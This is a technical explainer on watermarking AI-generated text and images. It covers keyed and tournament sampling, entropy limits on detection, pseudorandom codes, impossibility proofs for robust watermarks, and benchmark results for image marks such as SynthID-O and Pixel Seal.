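The computer scientist Scott Aaronson worked out a method that avoids this distortion at OpenAI in 2022. Aaronson, in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, describes it as replacing some of the randomness already present in a model's output with pseudorandomness. The seed gives each candidate word $v$ a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1, and the model picks the word with the largest value of $R_v^{1/p_v}$, where $p_v$ is the word's probability. For one possible set of numbers, the calculation looks like this:

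| Word | Probability $p$ | Keyed number $R$ | $R^{1/p}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| overcast | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.06 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.23 |

"Overcast" wins. "Cloudy" has the highest keyed number, but the exponent of 20 lowers its score so much that it would have needed a keyed number of about 0.97 to win. Averaged over all keys, each word wins with exactly its original probability. Such a scheme is called distortion-free. This one is usually called the Gumbel method, after a probability distribution that appears in an equivalent version of the rule.

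The detector recomputes $R$ for each word in the text and adds up the scores $-\ln(1-R)$. "Overcast" scores 1.66. In unmarked text $R$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the average score is 1. In marked text the winning words tend to have high values of $R$, which raises the expected score at this position to 1.89. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an earlier watermark from Meta, states that the sum for unmarked text follows a known distribution, so the operator can calculate the false positive rate exactly.

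With a fixed key, however, the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. It can also get stuck in a loop, because a repeated window leads to the same next word. *TextSeal* therefore switches at random between two keys. Its detector has no record of which key produced a given word, so it has to average the two scores. This halves the signal but reduces the noise only by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so the z-score falls by the same factor.

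*TextSeal2* merges the two keys into one set of numbers and blends these with fresh random noise. At equal variety, it detected 8 to 22 percentage points more of the marked 100-token answers than its predecessor, depending on the model. OpenAI's textGrain sets an explicit limit on the share of each word's entropy that the key may determine. In all three schemes, the mark can't use any randomness that remains after the operator fixes the key.

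### Tournament sampling

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's SynthID-Text, which gives each candidate word a series of keyed bits, one for each round of a tournament. Raschka's example has three rounds. "Grey" has the bits 1, 0, 1, "overcast" has 0, 1, 0, "gloomy" has 0, 0, 1 and "cloudy" has 1, 0, 0. The model draws eight entrants from its ordinary probabilities, in this case four copies of "grey", two of "overcast" and one each of the others. In each round, the entrants are paired and the word with the higher bit for that round advances, with ties broken at random. "Grey" and "overcast" reach the final, which "grey" wins because its third bit is 1.

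Thirty rounds would need more than a billion entrants, but a program can calculate the effect of each round directly. If $g_v$ is the word's bit and $G$ is the total probability of all words whose bit is 1, a round changes the word's probability from $p_v$ to

$$p_v' = p_v\,(1 + g_v - G).$$

With the bits above, three rounds raise the chance of "grey" from 50% to 82%. A different key could lower it by a similar amount, and the average over all keys stays at 50%. Tournament sampling is therefore also distortion-free. The model still draws at random, so answers can vary even under a fixed key.

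The detector measures the share of chosen words that have a 1, which is about half in unmarked text. By the formula above, the first round raises the expected share to $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14\big(1 - \sum_v p_v^2\big)$. This is 0.66 for the weather sentence, but only 0.505 if the model chooses between two words with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01.

For both keyed and tournament sampling, the guarantee covers each token separately. A whole answer can differ from what the model would have written if the same window occurs twice, because the key then favors the same tokens again. In one of Meta's tests on long written reasoning, 16% of positions repeated an earlier window. To deal with this, Dathathri and colleagues mark only the first occurrence of a window and sample normally when it recurs.

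Readers don't seem to notice the mark. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) reports that Google added the watermark to part of Gemini's traffic and found no statistically significant change in users' ratings. *TextSeal* found no perceptible difference in quality in 6,000 side-by-side comparisons across five languages.

### Why entropy sets the limit

For keyed sampling, *TextSeal* gives a lower bound on the expected sum of the scores $S$ over $T$ marked tokens:

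$$\mathbb{E}[S] \ge T + \left(\frac{\pi^2}{6} - 1\right) H .$$

$H$ is the text's entropy in nats, added up over all its tokens. Unmarked text has an expected sum of $T$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{T}$. The factor in brackets is about 0.645, so with an average of $h$ nats per token the expected z-score is at least

$$z = 0.645\,h\sqrt{T}.$$

At 0.7 nats per token, about one bit, 100 tokens are enough for a z-score of 4.5. If the model effectively chooses among only 1.2 equally likely words at each step, its entropy is $\ln 1.2$, or 0.18 nats per token, and the same z-score takes about 1,470 tokens. The required length is inversely proportional to the square of the entropy, because the signal shrinks with entropy while the random variation in each score stays the same.

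This square law applies to a detector that simply adds up the scores. *TextSeal2* proves a harder limit, that no distortion-free scheme can gain more evidence from a token than the entropy the key removes from the choice of that token. "Evidence" here means the expected logarithm of the likelihood ratio. That ratio is how many times more probable the observed pattern is in marked text than in unmarked text.

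About one in 300,000 unmarked texts reaches a z-score of 4.5. To keep false positives that rare and still find nearly every marked text, a detector needs at least $\ln 300{,}000$, or about 12.6, nats of evidence. A text from a very predictable model, with 0.18 nats of entropy per token, contains that much in 70 tokens. At 500 tokens it contains about 90 nats, far more than a mark needs, but its expected z-score is only 2.6 because adding up the scores uses that entropy inefficiently.

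Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee find a similar gap by studying texts of $n$ tokens in which the model becomes more certain as $n$ grows. In unedited text, a test that adds up the scores works only if the model's uncertainty shrinks more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$. With keyed sampling, a better test can work when uncertainty shrinks almost as fast as $1/n$. The basic version of textGrain loses this advantage, and no test can recover it. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace the loss to the finite table that textGrain uses to link words to keyed values, and show with a small counterexample that a scheme can keep the same amount of randomness without it.

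### How much choice current models leave

Training a model to give the answers people prefer tends to reduce entropy by concentrating its probabilities on fewer words. Services then often sharpen the probabilities further or cut off the least likely words, which leaves less entropy for a watermark, as Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) point out in *TTMARK*.

Published detection results allow rough estimates of how much entropy remains in a model's word choices. *TextSeal2* tested Qwen3.5-9B, an open chat model, on everyday questions with no sharpening. Marked tokens had an average score of about 1.39, against 1 for unmarked text. If the key had determined every choice, that score would correspond to no more than 0.6 nats of entropy per token. Since the scheme leaves some randomness alone, the model's actual entropy is probably higher.

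Rijo reports that OpenAI's mark is detected in about 80% of 200-token passages at a false positive rate of 1%. That implies a typical z-score of about 3.2, assuming the z-scores of marked passages vary as little as those of unmarked ones. Plain keyed sampling would give that result on text with about 0.35 nats of entropy per token. Here too, the model's own entropy may be higher, because textGrain deliberately leaves part of it unused.

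Applying the formula to these values gives the following lengths:

| Entropy per token | Keyed sampling, tokens for a z-score of 4.5 | Minimum for any distortion-free scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 nats (1.01 bits) | 100 | 18 |
| 0.60 nats (0.87 bits) | 135 | 21 |
| 0.35 nats (0.50 bits) | 400 | 36 |
| 0.18 nats (0.26 bits) | 1,470 | 70 |

A paragraph or two is therefore enough at the top of the table, while the last row needs several pages. Some kinds of text have even less room for a mark. Anthropic gives the example of "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", after which only "Mathematica" is correct. When Claude just proofreads someone else's text, only the few words it changes can carry the mark.

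The average also doesn't show how unevenly entropy is spread across the tokens. Suppose 200 tokens average 0.18 nats, but 180 of them are forced and the other 20 have 1.8 nats each. Scoring all 200 tokens gives an expected z-score of about 1.6. If the detector could identify the 20 unforced tokens and score only those, the expected z-score would be about 5.2.

*TextSeal* approximates this by running a second, smaller language model over the text to estimate the entropy at each position, then giving higher-entropy positions more weight. With this weighting, *TextSeal2* detects 78% of marked answers from Qwen3.5-9B using their first 100 tokens and 97% using their first 200, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Without the weighting, it detects 91% at 200 tokens. The weights don't depend on the key, so a poor entropy estimate can make the test miss more marked texts but doesn't make it flag more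 unmarked ones.

Production systems can also weaken a watermark for reasons unrelated to entropy. Many services save time with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model determines how many to keep, then adds one. In Meta's tests, these added tokens made up 37% of the text. When they were marked with a second, independent key, the detection rate of an earlier scheme called AutoMark fell from 91% to 60% at 200 tokens. With the same entropy available, *TextSeal2* reuses what is left of the keyed random numbers from the drafts, which keeps the rate at 89%.

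### Marking pairs of words and whole sentences

When entropy is spread too thinly, a scheme can combine several small choices into one larger one. TTMark does this with pairs of tokens. For each plausible next token, it calculates the probabilities of the token after that, then uses the key to influence the choice of pair.

Suppose each token has $h$ nats of entropy and the expected score is proportional to entropy, which is approximately true when entropy is low. A pair of tokens has $2h$ nats, so its expected score is twice as large. Pairing also halves the number of scores, so overall the z-score rises by a factor of $2/\sqrt{2} = \sqrt{2}$, the same gain as doubling the length of the text.

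The experiments agree well with this estimate. Chen and colleagues added pairing to three existing schemes and tested them with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. At a false positive rate of 0.001%, the SynthID-Text detector found 73.2% of marked texts with pairing, up from 50.3% without it. Converting their median p-values to z-scores gives a gain of 1.42 to 1.48 for all three schemes. Their formal proof is weaker than these results because it compares upper bounds on the two z-scores rather than the z-scores themselves.

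Pairing reduces the 1,470 tokens in the last row of the table to about 735. On the same assumption, groups of three would improve the z-score by a factor of $\sqrt{3}$ over single tokens, but the number of combinations to evaluate multiplies with each added word. Pairing also creates a synchronisation problem like the one in shifted images. Deleting a single word misaligns every later pair, so Chen and colleagues need a second detector that searches for the right alignment.

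A mark can also apply to a larger group of words, such as a whole sentence. *Semantic Differentiation for Tackling Challenges in Watermarking Low-Entropy Constrained Generation Outputs* presents SeqMark, which marks translations and summaries sentence by sentence. It converts each candidate sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses random planes to divide the space of such lists into regions. The key determines which regions are green, and the model generates candidates until one lands in a green region.

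Earlier sentence-level schemes failed on translation because good translations of the same sentence mean almost the same thing. Their average cosine similarity was 0.97, where 1 means that the vectors representing two sentences point in the same direction, so all the good candidates tended to land in one region. If that region was red, the system had to choose between a bad translation and an unmarked one. SeqMark generates a set of likely sentences, then subtracts their average, leaving only their differences. This reduces the similarity to 0.01 and spreads good candidates across the regions.

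By the chain rule for entropy, the token entropies, averaged over all the texts the model might write, add up exactly to the entropy of the whole sequence. The paper argues that the usual token-by-token calculation tends to underestimate the sequence's entropy, which may be true for a particular text but not on average. Marking whole sentences therefore adds no entropy but, like pairing, uses the existing entropy more efficiently.

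SeqMark is also some way from practical use. On single translated sentences, its detector found 77% of the marked ones, while a green list found 37%. But 23% of the sentences its detector flagged were human translations. If the test contained equal numbers of marked sentences and human translations, the false positive rate was also about 23%, hundreds of times what a large platform could accept. A single sentence gives the detector at most one green-or-red choice, though in a long document it could combine the choices from many sentences.

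HeavyWater, a scheme designed for low-entropy text, works on single tokens and matches keyed values to words by optimal transport, a method for finding the best pairing between two distributions. *TextSeal2* suggests that this kind of optimisation can't add much once the scoring rule is fixed. On 5,169 next-word distributions from Qwen3.5-9B, the paper's simpler method reached on average 97% of the best possible signal-to-noise ratio for a weak mark. Changing the scoring rule or the size of the group that the key acts on offers more room for improvement.

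These methods can bring the number of tokens needed for detection closer to the limit in the table's last column, but none can go below it without distorting the text. For a very predictable model, reducing that number from 1,470 toward 70 is worth the work, but the methods can't help with a forced answer such as "Mathematica".

### Undetectable marks and longer messages

Aaronson credits Christ, Gunn and Zamir with turning keyed sampling into a scheme with cryptographic indistinguishability, which means that without the key, no efficient program can tell the marked model from the unmarked one, even after requesting many answers. The model first chooses words with ordinary randomness. Once these words contain enough entropy that the same opening will practically never recur, they become the seed for the rest.

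Their condition for detecting the mark is that a text's empirical entropy, which is $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model would write exactly that text, must be at least on the order of $\lambda\sqrt{L}$. Here $L$ is the text's length in tokens and $\lambda$ is the security parameter, roughly the length of the key in bits. The square root appears, as in the z-score, because random variation in the sum grows with $\sqrt{L}$. With $\lambda = 128$ and 0.26 bits of entropy per token, a text would have to be about 240,000 tokens long, even ignoring constant factors. A weaker standard of secrecy requires less text.

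The marks so far carry no message. *StealthInk* (2025) argues that detection alone isn't enough to prevent misuse, and that a mark should carry several bits so that an investigator can trace a text's source. One way is to give each user a separate key and have the detector try them all. With 1,024 keys, equivalent to a 10-bit payload, the detector has 1,024 chances of a false positive. To keep the overall rate at one in 100,000, the threshold has to rise from a z-score of 4.3 to 5.6, which takes about 73% more text. A 32-bit payload would need about 3.4 times as much text as a mark with no payload, but the detector would have to try more than four billion keys.

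Assigning separate parts of the text to each bit avoids this search but leaves fewer tokens for deciding each bit. Either way, the payload can't exceed the text's entropy. If the entropy is 0.26 bits per token, the 0.1 bits per token that *SimpleMark* considers would use 38% of it, before any is set aside to limit false positives or withstand later edits.

### Comparing the bits in a text with the bits in an image

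A text of 500 tokens at 0.26 bits per token has about 130 bits of entropy, which corresponds to roughly $10^{39}$ equally likely texts. This is compatible with Aaronson's argument that nearly every answer is one of exponentially many possibilities, most of them about equally good. By the counting argument of Petrov and colleagues, a 256 by 256 picture can hold about 500,000 bits at a PSNR of 45 dB. That is almost 4,000 times the figure for the text, though this ratio doesn't necessarily measure how much more room the picture has for a mark.

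The picture's capacity counts slightly altered versions of one finished original, so it reflects a tolerance for change and doesn't measure which of those versions an image generator would produce. The text's entropy instead measures the uncertainty in the model's choice of words.

The closest textual equivalent to the picture's capacity would be the number of rewordings that a reader would accept as equally good. The model itself might almost never choose many of these, so the number could be well above $2^{130}$. But text has no counterpart to PSNR that we could use to decide which rewordings to count. A language model can mark a finished text by rephrasing it with keyed sampling, as *TextSeal2* notes, but the room for the mark is then the entropy of the rephrasing model.

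A fairer comparison uses the starting noise of a diffusion model, since the generator also needs this randomness anyway. A mark that uses only the signs of Stable Diffusion's 16,384 starting numbers has 16,384 bits available, about 126 times the entropy of the text. At 0.7 nats per token, the text would have about 500 bits, and the ratio would fall to about 32.

The detector can't recover all of these signs. If it gets 70% of them right and the errors are independent, Shannon's formula gives about 1,900 reliable bits. A text would need about 7,500 tokens to carry that many at 0.26 bits per token, or about 1,900 tokens at 0.7 nats (about 1 bit) per token. Both figures assume that nobody edits the text and that the detector uses the text's entropy perfectly.

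An image therefore still has more room for a mark than a text of ordinary length, but by a factor of perhaps 4 to 15 instead of thousands. The advantage also depends on what the picture shows. If the prompt asks for a plain red circle on a white background, the starting noise is just as random, but if every sample of noise leads to nearly the same picture, the detector may recover very little of the noise.

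## Proofs about what no watermark can survive

An image has more room for a mark than a text does, but room alone doesn't determine how much editing the mark will survive. Cryptographers have proved that some marks survive a given amount of damage, and that no mark can survive damage beyond certain limits. Much of this work uses pseudorandom codes, which can be embedded in both images and text.

### Codes that look random

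The redundancy in an ordinary error-correcting code is easy to see. The simplest code, for example, just repeats every bit. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, introduced codes whose structure shows only with the key. Without the key, no efficient program can tell the codewords from coin flips, however many it sees. With the key, a decoder still recognises a codeword that contains errors, and it almost never accepts a string that has nothing to do with the key. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) writes the error-correction condition as

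$$d_H(c,\hat c) \le \tau \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{Dec}(k,\hat c) = m .$$

Here $c$ is a codeword for the message $m$ under the key $k$, $\hat c$ is a damaged copy, and $d_H$ counts the positions where the two differ. The decoder recovers the message when at most $\tau$ positions differ.

In Christ and Gunn's construction, the key is a long list of parity checks. Each check names a few positions in the codeword, say three, and the bits there should contain an even number of 1s. An unrelated string passes about half of the checks by luck, and a codeword passes many more. If each bit is wrong with probability $p$, a three-bit check succeeds with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12(1-2p)^3$. With 10,000 checks, the results are:

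| Wrong bits | Checks passed | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 51 |
| 30% | 53.2% | 6.4 |
| 40% | 50.4% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 0 |

The encoder adds some errors of its own, because without them an observer could work out the checks from a collection of codewords. The proof that these errors hide the checks relies on a standard cryptographic assumption, that hidden parity patterns are hard to find in noisy data.

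Shorter checks tolerate more errors, but an attacker can find them more easily by trying every combination. For three-bit checks on a codeword of 16,384 bits, there are about 730 billion combinations, few enough for a determined attacker to try. Christ and Gunn's proof therefore requires checks that get longer as the codeword does.

Text schemes that seed each choice from the previous $\ell$ tokens tolerate errors in only about one of every $\ell$ tokens. Reducing $\ell$ raises this tolerance but makes seeds repeat more often. A pseudorandom code can tolerate a fixed rate of random errors without making its outputs repetitive.

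*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) argues that robust undetectable watermarks require pseudorandom codes. If someone asks a marked model for a string of random bits, the answer has to look random, and the detector has to recognise it even after some errors. The model's answers would then be a pseudorandom code.

### Placing a codeword in text and in starting noise

To mark a text, Christ and Gunn replace some of the model's randomness with a codeword. Suppose the model has only two tokens, 0 and 1, and would write 1 with probability 30%. If the next bit of the codeword is 1, the marked model writes 1 with probability 60%. If the bit is 0, it always writes 0. Since the codeword looks like coin flips, the model still writes 1 in 30% of cases overall, and the token agrees with the codeword 80% of the time. If the original probability of a 1 were only 1%, they would agree 51% of the time. The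 detector treats the text as a damaged copy of the codeword, so predictable tokens add errors even to unedited text and leave less tolerance for edits.

Gunn, Zhao and Song, in *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models*, use a codeword to set the signs of the 16,384 numbers in Stable Diffusion's starting noise. Gaussian Shading works in much the same way, but their scheme uses a fresh codeword for every picture. They trained a neural network to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones, using 7,500 of each, and on new pictures it did no better than guessing. The same network learned to recognise the three other schemes in the test perfectly.

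Running the generator backwards on an unedited picture recovers about 90% of the signs, which corresponds to the first row of the table. The detector can tolerate many more errors than that. After JPEG compression at quality 20, which visibly blurs the picture, it still found 94% of marked pictures at a false positive rate of 1%. Reading a message requires a separate decoder, which is slower and less robust than the detector. Gunn and colleagues recovered messages of up to 2,500 bits from unedited pictures, and 512 bits when the mark also had to withstand attacks. They used three-bit checks and warn against relying on the scheme where undetectability is critical.

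### Insertions and deletions

Parity checks refer to numbered positions. Replacing the first symbol of a binary codeword causes at most one error, but deleting it moves every later symbol up a place, and about half of them then differ from the correct bit for their new positions. Deleting one word can therefore do as much harm to the watermark as replacing the whole text at random.

A one-pixel shift does the same to an image, but the image detector has only tens of thousands of shifts to search, while there are about $2 \times 10^{20}$ ways to delete ten tokens from a 500-token text. A detector with access to the original sequence could align it with the edited text without trying every possible deletion. But a pseudorandom code produces a new codeword each time, and the detector doesn't have that codeword.

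Christ and Gunn spread each bit of the codeword over a block of random-looking bits, most of which match it. They avoid the usual remedy for deletions, which is to insert markers at regular intervals, because regular markers would make the code recognisable. In a block of 101 coin flips, the majority typically leads by about eight, so it usually stays the same if random deletions shift the block's boundaries a little. This works only if the deletions are spread fairly evenly, and the proof also assumes that the text seldom repeats words.

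Golowich and Moitra (2024), in *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, remove both restrictions. They measure damage by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Changing "The weather is cold" to "The weather today is cold" gives an edit distance of one, even though the last two words have moved.

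The scheme by Golowich and Moitra ignores word order within a block. Each symbol in a large alphabet stands for a position in a hidden binary codeword. That position holds a 1 if the symbol occurs anywhere in the block and a 0 otherwise. An insertion or deletion can then change at most one hidden bit, and a substitution at most two. Golowich and Moitra choose the block's length so that about half the positions would be 1 by chance, as in a random string. They prove that the resulting watermark is undetectable and survives edits to a fixed share of the text, even if an adversary chooses the edits.

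That share may be very small, because it shrinks with the square of the text's entropy rate, meaning its entropy as a fraction of the maximum that the vocabulary allows. For a code with 1,000 symbols, the proof also requires a vocabulary of more than 64 million tokens even under generous assumptions, which is hundreds of times what current models have. Golowich and Moitra acknowledge this limitation and suggest treating groups of tokens as single symbols. Their theorem shows that edit-robust marks are possible in principle, but it gives no usable guarantee for a page of ordinary prose.

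Tracing an edited text to a particular user is harder still. *Watermark Forensics for Generative Models* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves that identifying one of $N$ users takes about $\ln N / h$ tokens at an entropy of $h$ nats per token. For a million users and a very predictable model with 0.18 nats per token, that is about 77 tokens. But the paper's decoder works only on exactly aligned text, and the case of edited text remains open.

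### Text with little entropy

The proofs by Christ and Gunn and by Golowich and Moitra assume more entropy than real text tends to have. They require many tokens to have entropy equal to a fixed fraction of the maximum, which is about 17 bits for a vocabulary of 100,000. Published detection results for current models suggest averages of around one bit or less. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, prove that it is enough for a fixed share of tokens to have one bit of entropy each, however large the vocabulary.

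The key assigns every token in the vocabulary a 0 or a 1. At each step the model draws two candidates from its ordinary probabilities. If their bits differ, the model writes the candidate whose bit matches the codeword. Otherwise it picks either at random. Suppose two equally likely tokens are the only options. The candidates differ half the time, and different candidates have different bits half the time, so the codeword determines the choice in a quarter of cases. In the other three quarters, the token matches the codeword with probability $\tfrac12$, so the overall probability of a match is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac34 = \tfrac58$.

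The scheme survives random substitutions of just under half the tokens, under the same kind of cryptographic assumption that Christ and Gunn use. It also withstands random deletions, but only if the errors behave like independent coin flips, which Mazor and colleagues consider unrealistic for natural language. They can also handle edits chosen by an adversary if they assume a less established conjecture. The tolerable share of edits is then roughly proportional to the fourth power of the share of tokens that have a bit of entropy, so halving the share of such tokens reduces the tolerable share of edits about sixteenfold.

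The "sufficiently long" texts in proofs like these can be very long. When 62.5% of the bits are right, reaching a z-score of 4.5 takes about 83,000 of the three-bit checks described above, and therefore at least that many tokens. Plain keyed sampling reaches the same score in about 100 tokens with one bit of entropy each, although it isn't undetectable in the cryptographic sense. A single Stable Diffusion image provides 16,384 signs that the detector can read with 90% accuracy, so the same kind of code is already practical in images.

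### The limit for independent corruption

Both Christ and Gunn's code and the low-entropy scheme stop working when half the bits are wrong. Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, prove that no better design could avoid this. They consider any keyed code that carries no message and only has to be recognised after tampering. If its alphabet has $q$ symbols, no such code can both keep false positives rare and survive independent corruption of more than a share

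$$\alpha^* = 1 - \frac1q$$

of its symbols. For binary codes the limit is one half.

The proof replaces every bit of a codeword with the result of a new coin toss. The codeword 10110100 might become 11010001, for example. Four of the eight bits have changed, which is the average, and the other four match only by chance. The new string is random and contains no information about the codeword, so a detector that accepted such strings would also accept random strings that nobody had marked. With four symbols instead of two, a random replacement matches the original a quarter of the time, so replacing every symbol changes three quarters of them on average.

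Francati and colleagues also show that the limit is exact. If the key is the codeword, and the detector accepts any string close enough to it, the mark survives every rate of independent corruption below $1 - 1/q$. That code produces the same output every time, so it is useful only for the proof.

For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the formula gives a limit of 99.999%, but it allows any token to replace any other, and a real text offers far fewer choices. Mazor and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a long series of the words "Zero" and "One", each with probability one half. By changing at most half of the words, an editor can reach half of all possible series. Either some of those edits remove the mark, or the detector flags at least half of all random series. With one bit of entropy per word, the limit is that of a binary code, even if the vocabulary is large.

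### An ordinary crop

Francati and colleagues then tested the image mark of Gunn and colleagues to see whether everyday edits come close to the limit. Noise, blur and colour changes never corrupted more than 26% of the signs, even when they visibly damaged the picture. JPEG compression at quality 15 corrupted 32%. But cropping a narrow border and enlarging the rest to the original size corrupted nearly 50% (48.07% in one example). The picture looked the same, and the mark was gone in every one of more than a thousand trials.

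They make a serious case that images are the more fragile medium. A text's mark is carried by its words, so corrupting half of them means rewriting the text, and a reader may notice a loss of quality or meaning. An image's mark is carried by signs in its starting noise, which are invisible. Viewers don't care exactly where each object sits in the frame, so a single harmless edit can disturb thousands of these signs. This tolerance for small changes leaves a lot of room to hide a mark in an image, but it also lets an editor destroy the mark. People often crop pictures, so the mark can disappear without anyone intending to remove it.

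However, the test covered only one design, of a kind already known to be weak against geometric edits. Other image marks, such as WAM, survive much heavier crops.

The theorem doesn't explain the failure either, because it concerns symbols that change independently, and Francati and colleagues acknowledge that a crop is a different kind of change. They attribute the damage to resizing, which recalculates every pixel. But shrinking a picture and enlarging it again also does this, and in their test it made only about 12% of the signs wrong. Cropping the picture and filling the border with black, which leaves the rest in place, gave about 17%. The error approached 50% only when the content moved relative to the frame. This suggests lost synchronisation, in which case much of the mark may still be in the picture. A detector that first works out how the picture has moved may then be able to recover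 the mark, which would be impossible if the symbols were truly random.

Several image systems estimate how someone has geometrically transformed a picture. *Estimation of geometric transformation matrices using grid-shaped pilot signals* (2026) does this from a grid-shaped signal in the picture. *Geometric Image Synchronization with Deep Watermarking* (2025) trains a network to make the estimate, which makes other marks more robust to such changes. The estimate can be wrong, though, and the extra step takes more computation. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (2025) adds a pattern that reveals flips, rotations and crops, but this somewhat reduces robustness to changes in pixel values. Adding a pattern to the finished picture also gives up the strict undetectability that motivated the codeword.

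A text mark with fixed positions would be just as fragile, since deleting the first word misaligns everything after it. The crop test therefore compares text in general with an image mark that can't be realigned. It shows that a picture can lose its mark without visible harm, which matters to designers, but not that a well-synchronised image mark is more fragile than a text mark.

### The impossibility of strong watermarks

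*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves a broader limit that applies whether or not the mark uses a code. The paper calls a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without significantly lowering the quality of the content. A weak watermark only has to survive a specified set of changes.

"Watermarks in the Sand" proves that strong watermarks are impossible if the attacker can do two things. The first is to judge whether an output is a good response to the prompt. The second is to make random changes that often preserve quality and that together can lead to a wide range of other good responses. To keep false positives rare, a detector can flag only a small share of all good responses, so an attacker who can reach the rest will almost certainly find an unmarked one. The attacker needs neither the watermark's key nor a model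 as capable as the one that made the original. The new response doesn't have to mean the same thing as the original, since a student, for example, only needs an essay that would get the same grade.

This reasoning applies to both text and images. Zhang and colleagues removed the marks that three schemes put in text, and they report success against marks in images. GPT-4 rated the original texts only slightly better than the versions with the marks removed.

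*CLUE-MARK* (2024) reaches a related conclusion for images with a much shorter argument. Suppose a mark is undetectable, so that pictures marked under two different keys are equally good. If the first key's detector accepted every equally good version of a marked picture, it would also accept pictures marked only under the second key, which are false positives. The argument rules out perfect robustness, which is far more than most applications need.

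The assumptions of *Watermarks in the Sand* don't always hold. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) re-examines the result and sets out its formal conditions. An attacker must be able to get from any good response to any other through a series of acceptable changes, and the number of changes needed depends on how quickly a random series of them spreads across the whole set of good responses. If the good responses form separate clusters, or the spread is very slow, the theorem gives the attacker little practical help. A prompt with only one correct answer gives the attacker no other response to move to, but that answer also has no room for a watermark.

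Judging quality can also be difficult. *Disappearing Ink* (2025) argues that no efficient test can tell in general whether an altered computer program still does what the prompt asked. It links this to the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve for every program. The standard of quality also depends on the attacker's purpose. An attacker who wants any convincing picture of a flood has more acceptable alternatives than one who needs a particular picture to stay recognisable.

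Zhang and colleagues expect both assumptions to become easier to satisfy as models improve, since a model that can write a good answer can usually judge one. They still see uses for weak marks, such as keeping AI output out of training data or making misuse less convenient. Golowich and Moitra likewise design for "honest" or "lazy" adversaries, such as an editor who only wants to improve a text or a student with an essay due in an hour.

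## Experiments on images: everyday edits and regeneration by AI

Experiments test how close real image watermarks come to these limits. Everyday edits seldom remove the best current watermarks, but redrawing the picture with an AI model often removes them, even when the user isn't trying to.

### Google's test of SynthID-O

Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version of Google's image watermark that other companies can obtain through partnerships. They watermarked 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard research collection, at 512 by 512 pixels, and applied 30 kinds of edit. They chose the strength of each edit at random from a fixed range in one run and used the strongest setting in another.

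A detector in use has one threshold and no information about what has happened to a picture. The team therefore set a single threshold for each system so that the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked pictures on average across the most severe edits. They say earlier papers neglected this and reported overly optimistic results.

At random strengths, SynthID-O's detector found 99.98% of the marks, which means it missed one in 5,000. It found 99.72% at the severest strengths and 98.06% when severe edits came in combination. The best rival, Meta's WAM, found 90.62% at random strengths and 83.37% at the severest. The table gives the percentage of marks found for five of the eight systems:

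| Edits | SynthID-O | WAM | Video Seal 1.0 | TrustMark-Q | StegaStamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 81.3 | 99.9 | 99.7 | >99.9 |
| Noise | >99.9 | 100 | 99.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Loss of quality | >99.9 | >99.9 | >99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Spatial | >99.9 | 84.3 | 67.6 | 40.9 | 25.5 |
| Combinations | >99.9 | 96.1 | 84.8 | 65.1 | 49.7 |
| Severest combinations | 98.1 | 56.0 | 31.2 | 21.5 | 27.5 |

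Spatial edits, which move the content within the frame, cause most of the damage to rival watermarks. All of the marks made by StegaStamp, a research system from 2020, survived noise and loss of quality, but only a quarter survived spatial edits.

Google's lead is probably larger because of the choice of edits. Gowal and colleagues say that training for the relevant edits is key to robustness, and they picked these 30 as the ones that any large system should withstand. SynthID-O may well have been trained on most of them, whereas its rivals were trained on other sets. The result still shows that one mark can survive a long list of everyday edits without visibly harming the picture.

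Reading the payload is harder than detecting the mark. Without error correction, SynthID-O's decoder got 99.59% of the 136 bits right after edits of random strength and 98.07% after the severest edits. After the severest combinations of edits, it got 89.46% right, so about 14 bits were wrong. Google trained separately for detection, which raised the share of marks found after these combinations to 98%, from the roughly 92% that counting correct payload bits would have found.

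To measure visibility, the team showed people 1,000 AI-generated pictures, marked or unmarked, and asked them to look for flaws. They collected 10,000 ratings for each system and compared how often people reported flaws in marked and unmarked pictures. SynthID-O had the smallest difference, followed by Video Seal 1.0, InvisMark (from Microsoft) and WAM. StegaStamp resists noise but had the largest difference. Automatic measures predicted people's ratings poorly. TrustMark-Q and an early version of Video Seal scored well on these measures but badly with people.

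### Pixel Seal and other newer results

Meta released Pixel Seal, a 256-bit mark, in December 2025, after Google's test. In *Pixel Seal*, Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) tested it on 1,000 AI-generated pictures of 1280 by 1280 pixels. The decoder read 97% of the bits correctly after changes to colour and brightness, 98% after compression and 95% after geometric edits. Video Seal 1.0, which also carries 256 bits, reached 83% after geometric edits. MBRS, an older 256-bit system that survives compression almost perfectly, reached 52% after geometric edits, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

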